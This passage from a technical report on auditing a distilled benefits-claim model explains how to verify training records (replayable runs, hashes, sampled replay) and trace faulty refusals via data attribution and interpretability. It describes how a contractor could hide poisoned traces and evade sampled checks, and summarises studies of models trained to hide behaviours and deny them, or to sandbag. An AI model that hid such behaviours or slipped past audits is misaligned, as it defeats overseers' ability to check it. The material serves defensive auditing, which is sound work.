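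Since results vary between runs, the office needs about three students in each group. It can start with a pilot on 10,000 claims, about the size of most published experiments. It already has one of the six students needed for the full comparison.

| Added cost | Pilot, 10,000 claims | Full set, 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Control traces, four per claim | $180 | $1,800 |
| Training | 6 students, $140 | 5 students, $1,200 |
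| Total | $320 | $3,000 |
| Total at the slower speeds reported for similar work | $1,200 | $11,400 |

Repeating the on-policy stage adds about $60 per student. The pilot is cheap but could miss a trait that builds up only over the full set, so the office should run the full comparison before using the model to decide real claims.

All six students then decide 1,000 new claims that call for judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job. Nobody has to work out the right decisions, because the auditor only compares the two groups. These results are invented:

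| Refused | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher told that claimants understate hours | 41.0% | 43.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Control | 36.2% | 38.9% | 37.4% | 37.5% |

The 4.5-point gap is more than four times its standard error of about 1 point. The line about hours has probably made the students stricter on unrelated questions, and the office should use a control student instead. If the groups had matched, the auditor would also have compared how often they referred claims to staff or asked for more documents, since a related trait can grow more than the expected one.

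The control can't reveal a disposition that the teacher already had when Ai2 released it, because both groups would inherit it. To look for one, the office could train a third group on traces from a model in another family, such as Qwen 3 32B, for roughly the same cost again. A difference between the groups would show that the teachers pass on different dispositions, but not which teacher's disposition is the problem. To find that out, people would have to decide a sample of the disputed claims.

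## Checking that the stated data and recipe produced the weights

The comparison of student groups in the last section assumes that the office trained each student on the traces it says it used. An auditor can't confirm this by looking at the finished model. A contractor could have added 200 traces in which claimants from one district are refused, trained on all 100,200, and handed over only the original 100,000.

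An auditor can repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the contractor's. If she uses a different type of graphics card, rounding differences give her slightly different weights even if the contractor was honest. Two hundred undisclosed traces in the training data would also change the weights slightly. Unless she can remove the rounding differences, she has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest contractor can hide a change within that tolerance.

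### The available evidence

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and checkpoints | Looks for jumps and contradictions in the record | A small addition, or a carefully invented record |
| Lineage test | Compares patterns in two models' weights | Anything about the fine-tuning data |
| Proof of learning | Re-runs parts of the training and accepts weights that are close | Changes within the tolerance, and some forgeries |
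| Proof of training data | Tests whether the model fits each batch unusually well just after training on it | A few undisclosed examples |
| Re-run with recorded rounding | Repeats the training on another card and expects identical weights | Faults in the stated data or code |
| Simulated graphics card | Recomputes matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor | Errors in every other operation |
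| Bit-for-bit replay | Repeats any step on any supported machine and expects an identical hash | Faults in the stated data or code, and changes in steps that nobody replays |

GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium published a 9-billion-parameter base model with earlier checkpoints, training logs, code and the data for the main training phase. The consortium is still preparing the data for the final phase. These records make a false account of the training harder to maintain, because anyone can measure a checkpoint's loss on the published data and compare it with the log. But this check could miss a small undisclosed addition to the data, since 200 extra traces among 100,000 would hardly change the average loss.

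The weights sometimes contain evidence of their origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares models by features that survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the vectors that represent tokens. An auditor could use it to test whether the student started from Olmo 3 7B. She should look at the weight comparison, because the tool's first stage classes any two models with identical architecture specifications as related before loading any weights.

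A model's weights start as random numbers, and those for tokens that never occur in the training text can remain unchanged through training. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit on an NVIDIA B300 card, and found no such matches on an H100. This indicates what kind of card generated the starting values, but it doesn't establish which cards did the rest of the training and reveals almost nothing about the data.

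In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves many checkpoints and the auditor re-runs the training between some of them. Srivastava and colleagues, who propose a competing method, cite several later papers showing that a trainer can forge such a proof. They also estimate that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times the storage of their own method.

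Proof of training data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, relies on models temporarily overfitting the data they were just trained on. If the office says that step 5,000 used a particular 32 traces, the student should predict those traces unusually well right after that step. Srivastava and colleagues object that this may not always happen. The office's three passes over the same traces would probably make this effect even harder to detect, since by the third pass the student predicts all of them well. Donaghy and colleagues, who also have a rival method, argue that both kinds of proof could miss the few examples needed to plant a backdoor.

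### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make different GPUs produce exactly the same results. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each intermediate operation. The GPUs' 64-bit results differ only in the last digits, so rounding nearly always removes the difference.

Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 2.5 when rounding to whole numbers. If the trainer's card gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, and the two runs diverge. To prevent this, the trainer records "down", and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer records a decision only when the result is close enough to a boundary, because copying every decision would cause new mismatches. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both already round to 2, but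 copying "down" would give the auditor 1.

Three types of NVIDIA card produced identical weights with this method for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and for an image model with 23 million. The office's student is almost 70 times as large as GPT-2, and data-centre cards calculate much more slowly with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

Once honest runs match exactly, the two sides can use hashes to settle a dispute quickly. Each side hashes its checkpoints and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, where every hash above the bottom row is a hash of those below it. The top hash therefore covers the whole run. If the two top hashes differ, the sides go down the tree, following the earliest differing branch at each level. In a run of 10,000 steps, they can find the first step on which they disagree in about 14 comparisons. A judge can then re-run that one step to see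 which side is wrong, which also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

### Simulation, proofs and protected hardware

Hawkeye, which reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, requires no extra work from the trainer. The auditor only has to know which card the trainer used. Badash and colleagues found, for example, that the older Ampere cards add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while Hopper cards such as the H100 add all sixteen at once. Hawkeye's results matched the real cards' on all 100,000 random test multiplications.

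But simulation is slow. Simulating how an H100 multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit precision takes about 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, or roughly 2.9 billion operations a second. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the office's three SFT passes take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including those for the claims and rules, so simulating them all on that processor would take about 1,900 years. An auditor could simulate a few disputed multiplications at most.

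An auditor can use a cryptographic proof to confirm that a computation was done correctly, without repeating it. Creating such a proof takes too much computation to be practical for training. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to train an image model on one batch of 16 inputs.

Methods for proving which model produced an answer are more developed than methods for proving how a model was trained. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a particular model generated a particular reply, using about 72 times the usual computation per card. If the provider of a closed teacher offered such proofs, the office could confirm that all its traces came from the same model. FlashProve doesn't prove how that model was trained.

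Some graphics cards, including the H100, can also run training in a protected environment and produce a signed record of what ran there. This slows training somewhat, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one card.

### How Open-1B makes training replayable

The company Gensyn designed Open-1B, released in September 2026, so that every training step gives the same bits on any supported machine. Pretraining took 80,957 steps on 48 H100s and covered 400 billion tokens. To make the steps repeatable, Donaghy and colleagues had to hold constant everything that normally varies between machines.

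They started with the arithmetic. RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical routines, adds the terms of every sum in the same order on all hardware. It also always rounds twice when multiplying two numbers and adding a third, because some machines round once and others twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes other machines do the same.

The 48 cards also have to combine their results in a fixed order. In the main phase, each card adds the gradients from six small batches. The eight cards in each machine then add their totals in order, and the six machines combine theirs as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).

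A graphics card normally divides the work of generating random numbers among its processing units, so the number that a given parameter receives depends on how many units the card has. DePue's method of identifying cards relies on this dependence. Open-1B instead uses a counter-based generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position, so each parameter gets the same starting value on every machine.

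The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of cards either. The seed determines one long sequence of 4,096-token windows before the software divides them among the cards. Window 60 goes to card 12 if there are 48 cards and to card 4 if there are eight, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same step in both cases.

After each step, the software hashes the data, the parameters, the gradients and the Adam optimiser's running averages. Gensyn publishes these hashes and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. To replay a step, an auditor loads a checkpoint on one machine. The machine does the work of the 48 cards one after another, combines the gradients in the same order, updates the parameters and hashes the result. If the hash matches the published one, the stated data and code produced that step.

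Gensyn could test this to some extent during training because it ran the job in seven segments. Each restart began from an earlier checkpoint, and the developers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes.

At the speed reported for a machine with eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. A volunteer can replay the step right after a checkpoint in about 15 minutes, but to check a step halfway to the next checkpoint, she presumably has to replay the 50 steps before it, which takes about half a day.

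### The cost in speed and quality

The table shows how many tokens per second each version processed in training the same model.

| Version | One machine, 8 H100s | Six machines, 48 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Replayable, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Replayable, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Replayable, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

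Gensyn used the 8-bit version, which on six machines was 5.2 times slower than PyTorch, or 6.7 times slower with the hashes. The 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower on one machine. At $2 per card per hour, the 27.8 days of training would cost about $64,000, compared with about $9,400 to process the same text with PyTorch.

Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic because the replayable 16-bit version was even slower, and this choice seems to have made the model worse. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 16-bit PyTorch version on the same text in the same order, and its final loss was about 0.2 lower, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 22% higher.

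Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten tests. OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size, averaged 31.9 after pretraining on ten times as many tokens. The difference in tokens probably explains much of the gap, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the 8-bit arithmetic. On GSM8K, Open-1B scored 1.5% and OLMo 2 1B scored 3.3%, so neither could do school mathematics at this stage. Open-1B's replayable run covers only pretraining, not the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in which a model usually learns to follow instructions and write long traces.

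### Who has checked Open-1B

Open-1B is valuable mainly because outsiders can test the claims about it, but no one appears to have published an independent replay by early December 2026. In mid-November, Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, listed no audit results among its recent news and research.

Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as "proprietary", although they publish the training code and the program for replaying steps. If outsiders can't inspect RepOps, they have to use Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. An auditor could repeat a step in PyTorch and confirm that the result is close, but she would again have to choose a tolerance. The check would be much more convincing if a separately written program followed the same arithmetic rules and reproduced the same hashes.

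Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. It built RepOps for a market in computing power, where buyers need to check work done by suppliers they don't trust. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a newer business, a network of prediction markets in which AI models decide the outcomes and anyone can re-run the decision. Part of the fees goes towards buying back the network's token. This interest is a good reason to want someone else to run the first replays, although it doesn't affect whether the hashes match.

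### Replaying the office's training

The office's training run is small enough for an auditor to repeat in full. If the office uses 32 traces per step, three passes over 100,000 traces take 9,375 steps. The earlier estimate for this, including the claims and rules, was 120 GPU-hours, or $240.

The office doesn't need RepOps if the auditor can rent the same kind of machine. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same hardware with the same software. The auditor rents two H100s that the office doesn't control, installs the same software versions and repeats the training. This costs about $240, plus the cost of any extra time the deterministic mode adds. Before the real run, the office should train for 100 steps on two separately rented machines and compare the hashes, because even one operation without a deterministic version would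 make the later replay fail.

If training with the replayable 16-bit arithmetic were 12 times slower, as with Open-1B, the training and the replay would each cost about $2,900. RepOps would also have to support Olmo's design. An auditor could then repeat the run years later on different hardware. Most offices would do better to commission a cheap replay immediately, while H100s are easy to rent, and have the auditor sign the result.

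SFT is also simpler to replay than pretraining because the student starts from existing weights, not random ones. The office mainly has to fix the order of the traces, which it can save as a list. The auditor needs only the base model, the traces, that list, the code and the settings. Her final weights should have the same hash as the source checkpoint named in the office's manifest. She can then run the recorded version of the converter and check that its output matches the GGUF file on the office's machine.

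If the office adds on-policy distillation with stored scores, replaying that stage takes about 16 more GPU-hours, which cost about $32. With the standard method, the auditor would also have to reproduce all the student's attempts token for token.

### Replaying a random sample of steps

When a full replay is too expensive, an auditor can check steps at random. If she replays k of N steps and one step is altered, the chance that she misses it is

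1 − k/N

If *a* steps are altered, the chance that the auditor finds nothing is approximately (1 − k/N)ᵃ. If the contractor spreads 200 secret traces over 200 steps and repeats them in all three passes, 600 steps are altered. Packing the traces into batches of 32 and using each trace once alters only seven steps, but those batches look more suspicious. The table gives the auditor's chance of finding nothing.

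| Steps replayed, out of 9,375 | One altered step | Seven altered steps | 600 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 (0.5%) | 99.5% | 97% | 5% |
| 938 (10%) | 90% | 48% | almost 0 |
| 4,688 (50%) | 50% | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 8,907 (95%) | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Checking a small sample of training steps usually detects widespread changes but rarely detects a single altered step. That one step can still do a lot of damage, because somebody could edit the weights directly between two steps, and an edit of any size would count as one alteration.

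The auditor should draw her sample only after the office has handed over the hashes of all the steps. Otherwise the contractor could prepare an honest version of just the steps she will check. She should always replay the last part of the run too, because no later training can dilute the effect of traces added there.

Random checks also require a lot of storage. To replay a step from the middle of the run, the auditor needs the student's parameters and Adam's two running averages from just before it. At four bytes per number, these total 96 GB, so saving them at every step would take 900 TB. Saving them every 100 steps takes about 9 TB, and the auditor then replays blocks of 100 steps. Replaying ten of the 94 blocks at random would cost about $26 and miss a single altered step 89% of the time. Replaying the full run costs about $214 more, but it covers every step and requires no intermediate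 files.

### What remains unverified

A matching replay confirms that these traces and this code produce these weights. If the 200 harmful traces are in the published set, every hash will still match, so somebody has to examine the data and read the code. The replay would also match if the office had trained twenty students with the traces in different orders and kept the one it preferred. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the seed for the order after the office gives her the hash of the finished training set.

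The replay also doesn't check where the traces came from. To test whether the stated teacher wrote them, the auditor can have it compute the probability of each of the 800 million tokens, which should take about a day on one H100 and cost around $50. Text from a different source would often get unusually low probabilities. The auditor can't tell from these probabilities whether the office sampled fifty traces for a claim, kept the harshest one that reached the right decision and deleted the record of the others.

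The base model leaves a much bigger gap in the check, because the office's SFT accounts for only about 0.06% of the computation behind the finished weights, assuming Olmo 3 7B saw 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining. An auditor can re-run parts of the base model's training with the data and checkpoints that Ai2 has published, but can only check for approximate agreement. Repeating all of the pretraining would take nearly 200,000 GPU-hours and cost about $400,000.

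An auditor couldn't attempt this check with many other base models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The teacher's own training is just as hard to verify, but this matters less because that training could affect the student only through the traces and any stored scores. Hidden traits can still pass through both.

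Using Open-1B as the base model would let an auditor replay the student's entire training, from random initialization to the final weights. But Gensyn trained Open-1B on windows of 4,096 tokens, while a claim with its rules and trace averages about 12,000. The office would have to extend the model's context length as well as teach it to reason, and Open-1B is a much weaker starting point than Olmo 3 7B.

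## Tracing an answer to training data and to the model's internal workings

A matching replay confirms which traces the model was trained on, but it doesn't explain why the model got a particular claim wrong. To investigate that, an auditor can search the training text for the source of the error or examine the numbers the model computed while generating the claim.

In an invented example, a claimant writes that she works every Tuesday and Thursday, and gives her hours as 12, 20, 14, 15 and 17. The model correctly calculates an average of 15.6. It then writes "but her hours follow a regular pattern, so she is in regular work" and refuses the claim, although the rules contain no condition about regular work. When the auditor repeats the claim with 20 different seeds, the model refuses it 14 times. When the auditor changes the letter so that the working days vary from week to week, the model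 refuses once. The fixed days seem to cause most of the refusals, but the auditor doesn't yet know where the model learned to react to them.

### Searching for the same words

She starts with OlmoTrace, Ai2's tool for finding passages of a model's output in its training text. The tool relies on an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Looking up a phrase then takes about 40 steps, even among trillions of tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe five stages:

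1. Find every stretch of the output that occurs word for word in the training text. Keep only the longest version of each, and stop at the end of a sentence or line.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the output.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
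4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard score for how many distinctive words two texts share.

Tracing an average response of 458 tokens to training data took 4.5 seconds on a machine without a graphics card. At the disk speed Liu and colleagues report, an 8,000-token reasoning trace would take about a minute and a half.

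Ai2's announcement, quoted by Willison, says that OlmoTrace works with Olmo 3, and Ai2 explains that it can work with any model whose training data are accessible. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, so the office should index its own traces separately to keep pretraining documents from crowding them out.

Suppose the auditor finds two matches. The phrase "her hours follow a regular pattern" occurs in 240 of the office's traces, and "is in regular work" occurs in Olmo 3's pretraining text, in an old leaflet about another benefit.

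Neither match is evidence of a cause, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as such. The model could have written such ordinary words without seeing the leaflet. The cause could also be a set of traces that express the same idea in different words, which this search would miss. The top-ranked documents are often not even on topic, and an automated judge rated only 63% of them as relevant to the conversation.

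The decisions in the 240 traces are all correct, but 231 of them are refusals, because the office's claim generator happened to give people with fixed working days longer hours. So the student may have learned that fixed days mean a refusal.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. It does this without retraining:

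influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters and z is the training example. The auditor chooses f, the quantity she wants to explain, such as the log-probability of "refused" for this claim. The gradient ∇f is the direction in which changing the parameters raises f fastest, and ∇L is the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against ∇L. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the effect of z in directions where the other examples tightly constrain the parameters.

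Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇f = (2, 1) and ∇L = (−3, 1). Without H, the influence is −(−6 + 1) = 5, so the example seems to make a refusal more likely. If the loss has a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the first parameter counts only a tenth as much. The influence is then −(−0.6 + 1) = −0.4, so the same example seems to make a refusal slightly less likely.

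For 8 billion parameters, H has 64 quintillion entries, so nobody can compute it directly. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They approximated H with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately, and ignored the attention parameters. They cut every example off after 4,096 tokens. The office would have to raise that limit, because its claims and rules take up about 4,000 tokens before the trace begins.

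Their scores suggested that it helps when a teacher looks for another approach after reaching a correct answer. They tested this by cutting those passages from the traces and retraining. As predicted, accuracy fell modestly, from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on a programming test.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the training data and uses regression to estimate each example's effect on an answer. TRAK needs far fewer models. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters and compresses the gradients before comparing them.

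### How often these methods find the right examples

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on answers whose source they knew. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join, and then gave it new cases. Since the rules were invented, only the documents that taught a rule could explain a correct answer. For a rule taught by N documents, the researchers counted how many of those documents were among the N that a method ranked highest.

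No gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents for these rules. BM25, which only compares words, did much better because each rule had distinctive vocabulary. Repetition also made the right documents harder to find. In a second task with invented functions, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when one document taught each function, but 45% when fifty did. TRAK fell from about 90% to under 10%. The office's rules recur in thousands of traces, so its auditor faces the harder case.

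Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in a document contain the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document hides them. The usual loss makes this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A crucial token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts very little. Removing this factor and using only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The auditor should make both changes, since a student that has seen every trace three times will predict many tokens confidently.

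Layout can also distort these methods' results. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients produced by the same questions in different answer formats. Gradients from sets of questions on different subjects had a similarity of about 0.4 if the sets shared an answer format, where 1 means identical directions. Gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0. The office's traces all share one layout, so comparing them with each other is reasonably fair, but comparing a trace with a leaflet may not be.

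### Tracing Olmo 3's abilities to its pretraining text

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied a related gradient method to Olmo 3 7B. Georgia Tech led the study, which used the model and data Ai2 had published. The researchers sampled 5.68 million documents across 576 combinations of topic and format, from a pool of about 1.26 billion distinct documents. They averaged the scores within each combination because they considered scores for single documents too unreliable.

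Stories, conversations and customer-support pages helped most with questions about social situations, while technical documentation helped most with questions about science or factual knowledge. Such results can be hard to interpret. For example, the category with the largest effect on social questions was an odd combination, literature in the form of customer support.

To check the scores, the researchers trained the model further to forget the most influential documents on a topic, and compared this with forgetting random documents on the same topic. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that forgetting the influential documents did more damage on social questions. Matlin and colleagues also report weak evidence of this effect in one of the other three tests and none in the other two. On science reasoning, forgetting the influential documents did slightly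 less damage than forgetting random ones.

The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly 300 times as many as the office's SFT. An auditor could use this approach to learn which kinds of pretraining text encourage refusals, but it wouldn't show whether a single leaflet caused this refusal.

Tracing is easier in the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. Olmo became more likely to comply with harmful requests during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. Ai2 describes how the company Goodfire traced part of this change to published examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance.

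### Removing the suspects and retraining

The auditor can test her hypothesis about the 240 traces directly. She trains three students without them and three without 240 random traces about the same rule, and compares both groups with three trained on the full set. All use the same settings and keep the remaining traces in the same order. Each student then decides 500 new letters from people who work fixed days and average just under 16 hours. These results are invented:

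| Wrongly refused | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 31% | 28% | 34% | 31% |
| Without 240 random traces | 30% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Without the 240 suspect traces | 10% | 13% | 7% | 10% |

The suspect traces account for about two thirds of the wrongful refusals. The rest may come from similar traces that the search missed or from pretraining. She can look for a pretraining cause by giving the base model the same letters, along with a few worked claims as examples.

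The office already has one of the nine students, so the test costs about $1,900. Repeated retraining is realistic only because the student and its training set are small, and even at that scale the total compute can be large. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its influence scores by retraining, enough for 47 runs of the office's SFT.

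If the refusals had continued, the 240 traces could still have contributed to them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the training examples that seemed to affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions. They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters without those examples, which made up 2.5% of the training set. The effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. One plausible reason is that the models learned the same behaviour from the remaining examples.

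Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better than deleting the examples, and better than rewriting random ones. But this only shows that the examples are a good place to change the model's behaviour. They may not have caused the original behaviour. For the office, the result suggests that fixing the claim generator and adding traces in which people with fixed days and short hours qualify would be a better repair than deletion.

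### Probes

The second investigation looks at the model's activations. A model of this size typically has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A claim with its rules and trace averages 12,000 tokens, so a complete record is

12,000 × 32 × 4,096 ≈ 1.6 billion numbers

or about 3 GB at two bytes each. The auditor can save all of this on an ordinary disk, while the user of a closed model usually gets none of it.

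A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The auditor could train one on 1,000 letters to predict whether the model will refuse, using only activations from before the trace begins. If the probe predicts well, those activations already contain information about the decision. But the model may not use that information, so she also has to alter the activations and see whether the decision changes.

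*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tests a related method, which uses a model's activations to judge reasoning steps and choose between them. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, the method averaged 77.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% to 76.7% for three other methods. Its advantage was larger with an older Llama model.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

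A probe can find only what somebody trained it to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of patterns, called features, and describes each activation vector h as a combination of a few of them:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each a is that pattern's strength for this token, which is usually zero. The error term contains everything the features fail to capture. Training keeps this error small while using as few features as possible. Ideally, one feature would respond to fixed working days and another to reasons for refusal.

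Zhang and colleagues cite work that found such features in reasoning models and changed them to influence how the models reasoned. But many features have no obvious meaning. In *AuditBench*, a study of automated auditing, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) listed the 50 strongest features at each token and had a language model discard the tokens whose features shared no recognisable theme. Even after this filtering, the features hardly helped their auditor.

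Circuit tracing is an attempt to connect the features. The software estimates how strongly each feature activates those in later layers, and draws a graph from the words of the letter to the next token. The graph includes the errors, so a reader can see how much of the path is missing. Anthropic published the method in 2025 and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

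Long traces add another difficulty, because each graph explains one token and a trace has about 8,000. The auditor would start with the word "but" after 15.6, where the reasoning goes wrong. She would then need more graphs to learn why the model didn't correct itself.

### Measuring how much an explanation leaves out

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they affect the decision. The auditor uses the letter with fixed days and the version in which the days vary. At the point of decision, she measures s, the log-probability of "qualifies" minus that of "refused". Suppose s is −1.2 for the original letter and 2.0 for the changed one. She then runs the original again, replacing its activations for the weekday words in one layer with those from the other letter, and s rises to 0.7. The share of the difference that these activations explain is

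(0.7 − (−1.2)) / (2.0 − (−1.2)) = 1.9/3.2 ≈ 59%

The other 41% is still unexplained. As a control, she should patch the same number of unrelated words.

An auditor also has to decide which parts of the model to examine. In DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, Zhang and colleagues found that the attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) that attended most to the earlier reasoning were mainly in layers 8 to 16. When one model failed a problem, these heads showed the source of the error much more clearly than an average over all heads. Some heads in the first layers also appeared to focus on the reasoning because they attended mostly to punctuation and prepositions, which are more numerous in a long trace.

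### Comparing the student with its base model

The auditor can run the student and the base model on the same logged trace and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. Suppose that after "15.6 is below 16," the student assigns "but" a probability of 0.30 and the base model assigns it 0.02. In that case, the office's training made the wrong turn much more likely. If both assigned it 0.30, the tendency probably predated the office's training.

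She can also subtract the base model's activations from the student's. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues that used simple interpretability techniques to find out what some fine-tuned models had trained on. Those models had learned from documents describing a single behaviour. The office's training changes much more, including the layout and length of the reasoning, so most of the differences in activations will be unrelated to fixed working days.

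A student trained without the 240 suspect traces is a more useful comparison. It has learned the same layout and nearly the same reasoning, so the remaining differences are more likely to concern the error. Training runs also differ by chance, so the auditor should look for differences that appear in all three pairs of students.

### Blind tests of auditors

In this example, the auditor already knew which decision was wrong. Finding a fault that nobody has noticed is harder, and researchers measure how well auditors do it by planting faults in models. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't. Because all three successful teams had both, the result can't show whether the weights or the training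 data mattered more.

*AuditBench* has many more models, but it compares only ways of examining them and doesn't test whether access to the training data helps. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

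| Tools besides ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Trying many openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many texts without the chat layout | 58.0% |

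Only the honesty method needs the weights, and it did worst. Five such tools together averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on models trained on documents about their behaviour and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. The office's student also learned from demonstrations, so it probably belongs to this harder group. Having the model file still helps, because the best methods require choosing the start of a reply or removing the chat layout, and many closed services don't let an outsider do either.

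Blind tests with human auditors are usually too small to give a reliable success rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether one team of auditors could recognise which of ten models were underperforming on purpose. Probes and sparse autoencoders looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the team knew the answers.

These success rates limit what the office can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the benefits model has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor's method finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is still

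0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With ordinary chat alone, it would be 6.7%. The office can estimate its own auditor's success rate by planting different faults in ten spare student models, at about $240 each, and counting how many she finds.
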